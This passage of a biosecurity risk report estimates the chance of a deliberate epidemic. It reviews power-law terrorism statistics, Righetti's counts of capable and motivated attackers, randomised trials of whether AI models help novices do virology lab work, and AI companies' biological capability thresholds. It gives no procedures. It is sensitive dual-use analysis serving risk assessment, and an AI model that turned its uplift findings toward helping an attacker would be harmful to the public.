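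For terrorism, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a curve on which attacks that kill ten times as many people are only about three times rarer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, recommend checking such a curve against the frequency of smaller events, and this one fits them badly. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. On their curve, about 13 of those should have killed ten or more people, but only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anybody, and they killed five.

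The mismatch has two likely causes. Their curve starts at one death per attack, while the list includes hoaxes and failures. They also switch between casualties and deaths, citing Aum Shinrikyo as an example of more than 1,000 casualties, which is true only if the injured are counted. If one incident in 42 is deadly, the estimate for terrorism falls about fortyfold before any correction for injuries.

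The philosopher David Thorstad thinks even these low numbers have little credible support. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he contrasts them with Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100, which is orders of magnitude higher than the power-law figures. A reader replied that do-it-yourself biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than today's, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of that yet. Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede a similar point, that their historical models leave out new technology. The reply is a good reason not to treat the low figures as an upper limit, but it doesn't support Ord's estimate of 1 in 30.

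### Do bombings say anything about epidemics?

Clauset and Woodard also split their data by weapon. They put the chance of at least one chemical or biological attack killing 2,749 or more people over the 40 years at 2.3%, compared with 37% for explosives. The chemical and biological figure is about 0.06% a year, with a 90% interval from zero to 0.2%. Righetti's estimate of 0.15% is higher even though he counts only attacks by lone wolves that kill more than 10,000 people, so it must be based on arguments about biology and people rather than on the past frequency of attacks.

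The estimated rate depends heavily on which attacks the curve is fitted to. Extending the curve for all weapons to attacks that kill 20 million people, roughly the excess deaths from COVID-19, gives one such attack in about 27 million years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's curve for chemical and biological weapons gives one in about 4,500 years.

The comparison is also doubtful because the number of people near a bomb or a gunman limits how many can die, whereas an epidemic can keep growing as long as each infected person infects more than one other on average. Below that rate, it dies out. A smooth curve fitted to bombings would miss the very large death tolls possible when an epidemic keeps growing.

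JASON makes the same point about nuclear terrorism. The overall curve combines many kinds of attack, and if one kind is very deadly but has never happened, the curve contains no information about it. Bombings and shootings can still help answer the narrower question of how often people try to kill large numbers of strangers, but they don't show whether a virus would spread.

JASON suggests filling the gap with evidence specific to biological threats, such as hoaxes, statements of intent, purchases of restricted materials and failed attempts. If these were statistically related to small attacks, they might also help predict larger ones. But most published cases involve toxins or hoaxes, and JASON warns that groups may hide or exaggerate what they can do.

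### When the risk changes

All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past. In *Editorial*, Paddock (2013) reports that statisticians who discussed Clauset and Woodard's paper questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent and follow a single distribution. The assumption holds up better than one might expect for conventional attacks. The number of deadly attacks rose twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, yet the share that killed at least ten people stayed around 8%.

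Biology is different because the tools are changing. Suppose the annual risk was 0.01% for 40 years and then 1% for the last ten. The chance of seeing no epidemic in those 50 years would still be 90%, so a hundredfold increase could easily go unnoticed. An analyst can discard the earlier years as irrelevant, but ten years without an epidemic are compatible with a risk as high as 26% a year at the same 95% level.

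Past frequencies also reflect past policing. Clauset and Woodard note that their estimates are conditional on whatever governments were doing to prevent attacks at the time. A low rate may mean that few people attempted attacks or that the police stopped most of those who did. In the second case, the rate would rise if governments relaxed their efforts.

### Looking back from a world that survived

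Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them, so the Earth's survival alone cannot show that they are rare. When critics feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying it. As Ord and colleagues recount, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that even if such disasters were common, every observer would be living on a planet that had escaped them.

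Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date when the Earth formed. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from particle colliders was below one in a trillion a year.

This selection effect hardly matters for most of the estimates in biology. An epidemic that killed 10,000 people, or even a hundred million, would leave billions alive to record it, so its absence from the record is ordinary evidence about how likely such epidemics are. The effect matters for human extinction, because nobody would be alive afterward to observe it. But people could still have observed smaller catastrophes, and if small and large deliberate epidemics depend on the same skills and motives, the lack of any deliberate epidemic is some evidence against the largest ones.

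### When the argument is wrong

A calculated probability is valid only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues write this as a formula, in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, there is a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The chance of both a flaw and a catastrophe is then one in a million, so the reader's estimate of the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure.

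Most research has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, though most were small. An argument can also fail because its model omits something. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because they had overlooked how one of the bomb's ingredients would react.

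Estimates of terrorism risk also vary with the inputs and the attacks included. JASON put the chance of an attack as large as 11 September between 1968 and 2006 at 23%. Clauset and Woodard found a slight error in one of the constants JASON used. With better inputs, the same simple model gave 18%, and fitting it only to attacks with ten or more deaths gave 32%.

The correction matters most for tiny probabilities. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power-law estimate for terrorism is 1.4 in a million a year. If there is a 10% chance that the argument behind it is wrong, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 10,000, the combined estimate is about eight times higher. Righetti's 0.15% is much less sensitive. With the same 10% chance of a flaw, it falls to 0.135% if the true risk in that case is zero and rises to 0.235% if it is 1%. Nobody can measure the risk that remains if an argument fails, so the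 formula is more useful for identifying estimates that are too low to believe than for replacing them.

### Whether anyone can check the forecasts

The Department of Defense asked JASON whether scientific models could anticipate terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction. The group replied that nobody had documented a credible method. It mainly objected that a model of an event that has never happened cannot be validated, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon." Forecasters of terrorism have no equivalent to the physics of faults that earthquake forecasters use, and terrorists can change their plans in response to a forecast.

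JASON rejected the suggestion that urgency or the difficulty of social science excused these models from ordinary tests. It would accept a forecast of rare attacks only if the modelers also predicted smaller attacks that happen often enough to check, stated how the frequencies of small and large attacks are related, and gave reasons for thinking that both come from the same distribution. No published estimate for contagious agents meets all three conditions.

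Applied strictly, that standard would leave governments without a numerical estimate of the risk for some of the worst events they have to plan for. They would still have to set budgets and safety rules, and those choices imply some view of the risk even if nobody writes it down. JASON itself accepts that rough probabilities can help governments decide which dangers deserve money first. For research, it recommends breaking the problem into smaller parts that can be tested. In biology, these include how many people have the relevant training and how often people like them succeed at comparable laboratory work. Researchers can study both without waiting for an attack.

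## How many people could carry out an attack

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people in the world could make a virus and overcome the practical obstacles to an attack, with a 90% credible interval from 23,000 to 405,000. He sorts people by training, counts each group, and multiplies the count by two success rates:

capable people = people × laboratory success rate × operational success rate

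The operational rate covers everything outside the laboratory work, such as getting materials and avoiding the police.

The figure of 89,000 is the number of people who would be expected to succeed if everybody tried, and hardly anybody does. It is not a count of identifiable people, because Righetti gives science graduates a 1% chance of success in the laboratory, and the total is the same whether one graduate in a hundred is certain to succeed or each has a 1% chance.

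### Counting people by training

Righetti considers three groups and counts only the people in each who could afford the equipment. The first is people with a PhD in "wet-lab" biology, which means experiments on cells and other physical samples rather than computer work. The second is people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and the third is other working-age adults.

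American universities award about 2,600 relevant doctorates a year. Working-age people graduated over a span of about 45 years, but Righetti treats these as equivalent to 16, because fewer people took such degrees in the past and skills fade with time. He assumes that 60% of these people have enough money and that the worldwide number is 3.5 times the American one. Multiplying these figures gives about 87,000 people, which he rounds to 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. Similar calculations give 20 million STEM graduates and 200 million others.

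These counts are the best-supported part of the estimate, though the number of experts depends on who qualifies. The biologist Kevin Esvelt put the American figure at more than 500 new experts a year, perhaps a fifth of Righetti's. Righetti thinks Esvelt counted people who already have all the necessary skills. Righetti also includes people who could learn them, and gives the group a lower success rate to compensate. Either approach works, but combining Righetti's larger population with a success rate meant for Esvelt's specialists would overstate the number of capable experts several times over.

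### How long people keep trying

People are more likely to succeed at a difficult project if they work on it for a year than if they stop after a month, and most people stop early. Righetti starts with people who put in at least one month of effort and assumes that half of those remaining drop out each time the number of months doubles, so the share still trying after t months is 1/t. About a third would still be working after three months, a sixth after six months and a twelfth after a year. His 90% interval for the share remaining at three months is 20% to 60%.

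The evidence for this curve is indirect. Hadshar, who reviewed past CBRN groups, judged that at least 46% of 13 such plots had lasted three months and at least 23% a year. Many ended in arrests, so some plotters might have carried on longer, but the record also misses plots that people dropped early. Righetti also looked at more ordinary examples of persistence, including New Year's resolutions and a dieting study in which 71% of participants lasted three months and 44% lasted six. He treats the dieting figures as upper limits because making a virus is harder.

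Perseverance affects the total through the laboratory success rate. In the survey that Righetti ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, the median respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months of work, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. On Righetti's curve, 16% of those who start would stop between three and six months, 8% would stop between six months and a year, and 8% would last at least a year. Ignoring anyone who stops before three months, the overall chance of success is

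0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7% ≈ 1%

More than half of that 1% comes from people who work for at least a year. An AI model that helped only such people would therefore not help most of the people who start. Righetti illustrates the point with ten people, eight of whom would try for one month and two for three months. If one month of work gives a 10% chance of success and three months give 50%, the expected number of successes is 8 × 10% + 2 × 50%, or 1.8. If AI let everyone do three months' work in one, the expected number would rise to five.

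This approach's measure of capability also partly measures motivation. A person who could make a virus in two years but would give up after two months counts as almost incapable.

### Success in the laboratory

Righetti's central estimates of the laboratory success rate are 20% for wet-lab PhDs, 1% for STEM graduates and 0.05% for others. These estimates are for making one well-studied virus in a working laboratory without police interference, whether or not that strain could cause an epidemic.

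The evidence for these rates is weak. In a 2024 report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, 12 experts gave highly skilled people a 55% to 75% chance and novices 0% to 5%. Righetti's survey implies about 11% for PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates. The estimates are fairly close for novices but differ at least fivefold for highly skilled people.

Righetti also tried borrowing error rates from other kinds of work. Suppose a procedure has 100 routine actions, a trained person gets 2% of them wrong, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. A novice who makes four times as many mistakes has a chance of 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 0.02%. Quadrupling the error rate makes success more than 500 times less likely, so misjudging novices' skill even slightly would change the answer a lot. The calculation is also too pessimistic, because people can notice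 mistakes and start again, and someone who gets the first fifty actions right is probably better than average at the rest.

### Practical obstacles and the total

A person who could make a virus in a well-run laboratory would still have to acquire the materials, set up somewhere to work, avoid detection and release the result. Righetti compares this stage with other kinds of plots, whose success rates vary widely. Of 32 recorded plots against American presidents since the Second World War, only two injured their target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. He puts the success rate for novices in general at about 20%, then raises it because he needs the rate for those who have already succeeded in the laboratory.

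| Group | People | Laboratory success | Operational success | Capable people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 65% | 19,500 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 52,000 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.05% | 26% | 26,000 |
| Total | | | | 97,500 |

The last column is the product of the central figures. It is close to Righetti's 89,000, which comes from a simulation in which every input varies.

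Righetti's report gives inconsistent figures for the operational success rate. Its summary lists 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other groups as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". That would mean PhDs fail twice as often as the others, but Righetti argues that PhDs would cope better, so the figures must be success rates. A table in the main text gives 65% and 26%, but a paragraph above it gives 50% for people who have succeeded in the laboratory. The summary also gives the other groups a laboratory success rate of 0.1%, double the 0.05% in the main text.

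The table in the main text is the best choice because its percentages nearly reproduce the published total of 89,000. Using 50% for both non-PhD groups would give about 170,000 capable people, and the summary's figures would give about 152,000. The main table's own counts for the three groups sum to 171,000, probably because they are means, which a few very high simulated values pull upwards, while 89,000 is a median. None of these discrepancies changes the total by much more than a factor of two, whereas the top of Righetti's credible interval is nearly 18 times the bottom.

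PhDs make up less than 0.1% of the people counted but about a fifth of those who could succeed. The rest of the total comes from applying very low success rates to very large groups, so small differences in those rates greatly change the total. Raising STEM graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 2% would add 52,000 capable people to the total.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The low rates for novices are based largely on the need for tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that written instructions do not convey. Experienced biologists often say that a published procedure fails in a new laboratory until somebody adapts it, and that the people who know how to adapt it may never have written that down. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed said that new students need months to carry out established procedures even with a supervisor. A lone attacker would have no supervisor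 and could not safely ask for one. Aum Shinrikyo failed despite having trained scientists, which also suggests that tacit knowledge matters.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and they and their co-authors draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier for novices, but they think the simplest routes to causing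 harm do not require it.

American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a genetic engineering competition. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work with teachers, equipment and colleagues, but they are weaker evidence that someone could learn it alone and in secret. Supervised students are also an imperfect guide to attackers, because a student has to understand the work and produce publishable results, while an attacker needs only one attempt to succeed.

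The two sides mostly disagree about which skills are necessary. If making a known virus takes only routine skills, months of practice may be enough, and Righetti's 1% could be too low. If something usually goes wrong in a way that only an expert can diagnose, 1% may be too high.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude from a set of examples that AI models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. But even if the guidance is correct, a beginner might not be able to carry it out. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory tasks they could not otherwise do, which takes an experiment to answer.

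### Trials with novices

The largest such experiment is a randomised trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Of these, 77 were randomly chosen to have access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had the internet only. Righetti was one of the study's senior authors.

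The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus. They worked with a harmless virus. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and told the participants what to achieve but not how. The researchers used versions of the AI models without the usual safety filters, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do.

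The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters had also expected more successes. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

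The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Active Site concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that a large effect is unlikely but that there are signs of a modest one.

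Even a modest effect would matter in a large group. By Righetti's method, AI would add about 17,000 capable people if it multiplied STEM graduates' 1% laboratory success rate by 1.32, and about 70,000 if it multiplied the rate by 2.35, the upper end of the interval.

The results partly support both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, so watching a demonstration may replace some of that mentoring. Yet over 90% of participants in both groups failed to complete the central sequence.

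A real attacker's task would be harder in several respects. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and the participants completed separate, partly simplified tasks rather than one continuous project. They were also paid, and 84% attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, whereas on Righetti's curve half of a group of would-be attackers would give up within two months.

In other ways the trial was more restrictive than real life. Participants had 156 hours of sessions, about a month of full-time work, and were not allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help. For these reasons, the 6.6% cannot simply replace Righetti's 1%, but it is some evidence that the survey's median of 0.8% after three months is too low for the laboratory steps alone.

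Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) ran a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Ten novices on its staff tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, some with AI and some without. The AI users appeared to do somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a trial of ten people could have detected only a very large effect. Neither laboratory trial tested people with PhDs, so Righetti's 20% estimate for that group still rests on judgement.

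AI helped far more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices several sets of biology questions and problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, so the novices did not get all the help the models could give. The study tested whether AI can make up for missing knowledge, but not whether anyone could use that knowledge at a laboratory bench.

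### Company thresholds

AI companies set thresholds for biological capability and add safeguards when a model may have reached one. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model has "High" capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's comparable threshold that year was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Both companies activated the matching safeguards in 2025, Anthropic for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI for ChatGPT Agent. They had no firm evidence that these models had crossed the thresholds but could not rule it out.

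Words like "meaningfully" and "significant" don't specify how many more people would have to succeed, so Righetti proposes numerical thresholds. His laboratory threshold is met if a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus within three months by 10 percentage points. His threshold for practical planning is met if a panel of national security judges gives AI-assisted attack plans an average score of seven out of nine.

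If AI crossed both thresholds, Righetti estimates that laboratory success would rise to 40% for PhDs, 11% for STEM graduates and 1% for others. The number of capable people would grow from 89,000 to 981,000, with a 90% interval from 206,000 to 4.87 million. He leaves the operational rates unchanged, so the whole elevenfold increase comes from higher laboratory success rates.

The models in Active Site's trial probably fell short of the laboratory threshold. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the other group's, with a rough 95% interval from 10 points lower to 7 points higher. But the trial was shorter than Righetti's proposed test and its tasks were easier, so it did not directly measure whether the models met the threshold.

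### Newer models

Both laboratory trials used models from 2025, and some of the participants' failures came from bad advice that newer models no longer give. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examines the Active Site participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. It concentrates on a task in which people first had to choose the right components, which they could do entirely at a computer, and then assemble them by hand.

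The original study recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct components. Of these, 12 made the required product, a success rate of 21% at the hands-on step. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong components and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right components and a suitable method in their last attempt. Counting only those 29, the success rate was 41%.

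The 41% may overstate the whole group's ability, because people who chose correctly were perhaps also better with their hands. Even so, poor advice explains part of what looked like a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models did much worse than 2026 models on badly written questions, which novices are likely to ask. They expect a new trial to find a larger benefit. The original trial's estimate of 1.32 is therefore a poor guide to how much current models can help a novice, and is probably too low.

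AI also helps experts, at least in writing plans. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. Reviewers did not consider even the best of the plans fully workable.

Newer benchmarks come closer to daily laboratory work than the question sets of 2025 did. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data, including failed experiments and ambiguous images that seldom appear in published papers. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) test the harder skill of deciding what to do next in a research project. They gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects, each cut off at such a decision, and compared the agents' choices with what the laboratory had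 decided.

The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Reilly and colleagues found that a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that an agent had the necessary knowledge. Many of the tasks came from drug discovery, which requires more original decisions than repeating a published procedure, so these scores may understate how much AI could help someone make a known virus. An experienced biologist is also more likely than a novice to know which hint to give, so AI may help people with some training more than it helps novices.

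## How many people would try

The 89,000 people Righetti considers capable could cause a deliberate epidemic only if some of them tried to. He counts a person as trying if they put in at least a month of serious effort in a given year, because making a virus takes at least that long. This excludes people who tell a pollster that a pandemic would be good, and people who would press a button to start one but wouldn't do the work.

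Intent is the hardest part of the calculation to measure. Researchers can give novices a laboratory and count how many succeed, but they can't recruit a random sample of would-be mass murderers, and real plotters hide their intentions. Attempts are also too rare to measure with an ordinary study. If 0.03 per million STEM graduates try each year, a team that followed 100,000 graduates for ten years would have about a 3% chance of seeing even one attempt. Any estimate could go out of date quickly, because a war or a widely reported attack can change how many people want to kill.

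*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that analysts of cyberattacks can correct a wrong estimate by comparing it with how often attacks occur. Estimates for biological attacks depend on predicting what hypothetical people would do.

### Borrowing rates from other events

Righetti's most direct evidence is the 13 recorded cases of lone plotters who pursued a biological agent other than a toxin. Their education is unknown in about half of the cases, but at least half of the others had a degree, so he assumes that half of all 13 did. He divides by about 21 million STEM graduates over 30 years:

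13 × 0.5 / (21 million × 30) ≈ 0.01 per million person-years

Many of the 13 may not have wanted an epidemic, and other plots were never recorded, but Righetti assumes that these two errors roughly cancel out. Hadshar's review of past plotters gives about 2.5 cases involving STEM graduates since 1970, or 0.002 per million person-years.

His second comparison is with plots to kill the US president, of which Wikipedia lists 32 since the Second World War. The adult population averaged about 175 million over those 79 years, which makes nearly 14 billion person-years:

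32 / 13.8 billion ≈ 0.002 per million person-years

The main text of his report instead gives a rate of about 0.1, roughly forty times higher. This looks like a mistake. An appendix correctly calculates one plot per 400 million person-years, but the main text gives 32 plots per 400 million, apparently because he multiplied by the number of plots a second time.

The comparison is loose in any case. Someone who wants to kill a president usually has a particular enemy and an ordinary weapon, whereas an epidemic requires months of laboratory work and a willingness to kill strangers at random. Righetti also considers other kinds of killing:

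| Reference class | Events | Rate per million person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Lone plotters who pursued a biological agent other than a toxin, 1993–2024 | 13, about half by STEM graduates | 0.01 |
| CBRN plotters who might have chosen a pandemic agent, 1970–2024 | About 2.5 | 0.002 |
| Plots to kill a US president since the Second World War | 32 | 0.002 |
| Airline pilots who crashed deliberately, 1970–2024 | 6 | 0.3 |
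| All US mass shootings, 1976–2018 | 845 | 0.08 |
| US mass shootings in public places, 1976–2018 | 158 | 0.015 |
| US serial killers, early 2010s | 117 | 0.05 |

Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than pilot murder-suicide, mass shooting or serial killing, so he treats those rates as upper limits. The estimate depends heavily on which crime is used for comparison. Among 20 million STEM graduates, the rate for pilots would mean six attempts a year, while the rate for plots against presidents would mean one every 22 years.

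*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), which presents a method for rating the danger of AI models, bases its rate of occurrence on the 30 mass murders recorded in the United States in 2017, or about 0.12 per million adults. This assumes that biological attacks are as common as mass murders, which is hard to defend because nearly all mass murderers use simpler weapons.

### Starting from beliefs

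Analysts can also estimate how many people hold beliefs that might justify mass killing, and then how many of those people would act. Righetti compared the size of online forums about misanthropy, deep ecology and the apocalypse with the size of forums for mainstream causes whose level of support is known from polls. He estimated that about 450,000 Americans, or 0.2% of adults, might endorse such beliefs in a poll.

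He estimated how many would act by looking at better-documented movements. For example, about 450,000 Americans on the far right consider political murder justified, and the far right accounts for about 20 attacks and plots a year, or one for every 22,000 of them. Other movements gave very different figures, and he settled on a range from one in 6,000 to one in 600,000 a year. He also assumed that between 10% and 50% of violent attempts by people with misanthropic or apocalyptic beliefs would aim to cause a pandemic.

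In his simulation, the median number of Americans who support a violent version of these beliefs is 27,000. Taking the middle of the other two ranges on a logarithmic scale gives

27,000 × 1/60,000 × 22% ≈ 0.1 attempts a year

Dividing by 210 million working-age Americans gives a rate of 0.0005 per million person-years, with a 90% interval of about 0.00002 to 0.01. Righetti regards this rate as a lower bound because it covers only three ideologies and leaves out killers with no ideology.

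The weakest assumption is the one about pandemics. Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek, writing in 2022 for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, report that only 38 of more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019, or about 0.02%, involved biological weapons. People who hate humanity as a whole should be more interested in disease than the average terrorist is, but nobody knows whether they are a hundred or a thousand times more interested.

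In May 2025 a man who allegedly held "pro-mortalist" views, opposing human existence, blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others, according to *Palm Springs Explosion* (Donahue and B., 2025). GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremism online, links him to efilism, a movement hostile to all reproduction. Several prominent efilist influencers have justified, minimised or advocated violence, though not all followers see themselves as violent. The case shows that somebody will carry out an attack for these ideas, but it is no evidence that such people will spend months in a laboratory developing a weapon.

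Survey estimates are much higher. Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters what share of various groups would spend a month working on an epidemic weapon in 2026. Their answers for STEM graduates ranged from about 0.01 to 100 per million. At the top figure, 2,000 graduates would try every year. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question, and he uses the survey only as an upper bound.

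### Righetti's rates

In his final estimates, he gives more weight to the reference classes than to the survey. The last column below shows how many attempts a year each rate would imply if it held for everyone in the group.

| Group | People | Attempts per million person-years | 90% interval | Implied attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.03–3 | 0.045 |
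| STEM graduates | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.003–0.3 | 0.6 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 | 0.003–0.3 | 2 |

PhDs get a higher rate because they are more likely to think of the idea and to expect it to work. The interval for "others" is the same as the one for STEM graduates, although the central estimate is a third as large, so one of the two intervals may be a copying error.

These rates look high. The 0.03 for STEM graduates is twice the American rate of public mass shootings, even though Righetti believes epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer. This may be partly because the shooting rate counts only attacks that took place, while his rate includes people who give up after a month. Nobody knows how many people spend a month planning a shooting and then abandon the plan.

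The 0.03 estimate is also halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the 0.01 from past CBRN plots and the 0.1 from presidential plots. Righetti doesn't say that he calculated it that way, but if he did, correcting the presidential figure would lower his estimate to about 0.005, which is still inside his interval. An appendix to his report gives an even lower estimate of one attempt per billion person-years, or 0.001 per million, based on an average of the evidence from events and beliefs.

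Together, the rates in the table imply about 85 attempts worldwide between 1993 and 2024. Public records show 13 lone plotters who pursued anything other than a toxin, and few of them wanted a contagious agent. Either the great majority of attempts went unrecorded or the rates are too high. A figure closer to 0.005 for STEM graduates fits the published cases better, but someone who trusts the specialists' stories of hidden plots could reasonably keep 0.03.

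### Why most terrorists would avoid contagion

Most terrorists want something from living people, such as territory, concessions or attention. The philosopher Émile Torres (2016) argues in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity, and that Islamic State needs people to rule over. Even an epidemic that killed far fewer people would be a poor way to bargain, because the attacker could not call it off.

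The 2022 Combating Terrorism Center article stresses that a group using a contagious agent could not predict which communities the disease would reach, and would have to accept the risk of killing its own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State both had scientists working on unconventional weapons, but Righetti notes that the groups directed them towards chemical weapons and anthrax rather than contagious agents.

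Terrorists can also achieve their aims with simpler weapons. A bomb produces casualties and headlines on a chosen day, while a virus may never work. Terrorists tend to be cautious about new methods, but they don't always stick to what they know. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the 11 September attacks because of "its scale and complexity", but eventually went ahead. Since 2001, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), terrorists have only experimented with crude unconventional weapons of low lethality.

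### Who might want an epidemic

These arguments apply best to groups that have supporters to lose and demands to make. *Agential Risks* (2016), published under the name Phil Torres, considers who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone on Earth had one. A person who wanted human extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else's. States and political terrorists do not meet both conditions. Members of some religious groups have killed themselves, and other groups have wanted to purge the world of unbelievers, but Torres found no notable group that combined the two aims.

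Few attackers would need to go so far, since a person can want an epidemic that kills 10,000 people, or ten million, while expecting to survive it. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) distinguishes four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. Aum Shinrikyo wanted the war and expected its own members to survive. Ted Kaczynski, the American who mailed bombs to scientists and executives, wanted to end industrial society. Righetti's interviewees said both might have pursued a virus if modern biology had been within their reach.

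Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity, whether from despair, delusion or a private philosophy. They find groups less worrying, since the members would have to share an ideology that calls for mass death. They identify three ideologies that might. Some apocalyptic movements, religious and otherwise, believe that a corrupt world must perish before a better one can begin. Some radical environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet, and in 1989 an article in the *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would kill only humans. The third is an extreme form of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality aims to minimise suffering, which could imply that ending all life would be kind. They know of no violent group that has adopted it.

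Lone attackers have fewer allies to protect, so they may be more willing to kill at random. But a "handful" in 8 billion is only about one person per billion, and the record of people with private motives is less alarming than one would expect from the argument. Roughly 17% of the bioterrorism incidents in START's older database involved such motives. According to a study cited in the 2022 Combating Terrorism Center article, chemical and biological attackers with such motives were most likely to target individuals and to contaminate food or other products. Most seem to have had a grudge against a particular person.

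### Waves and imitation

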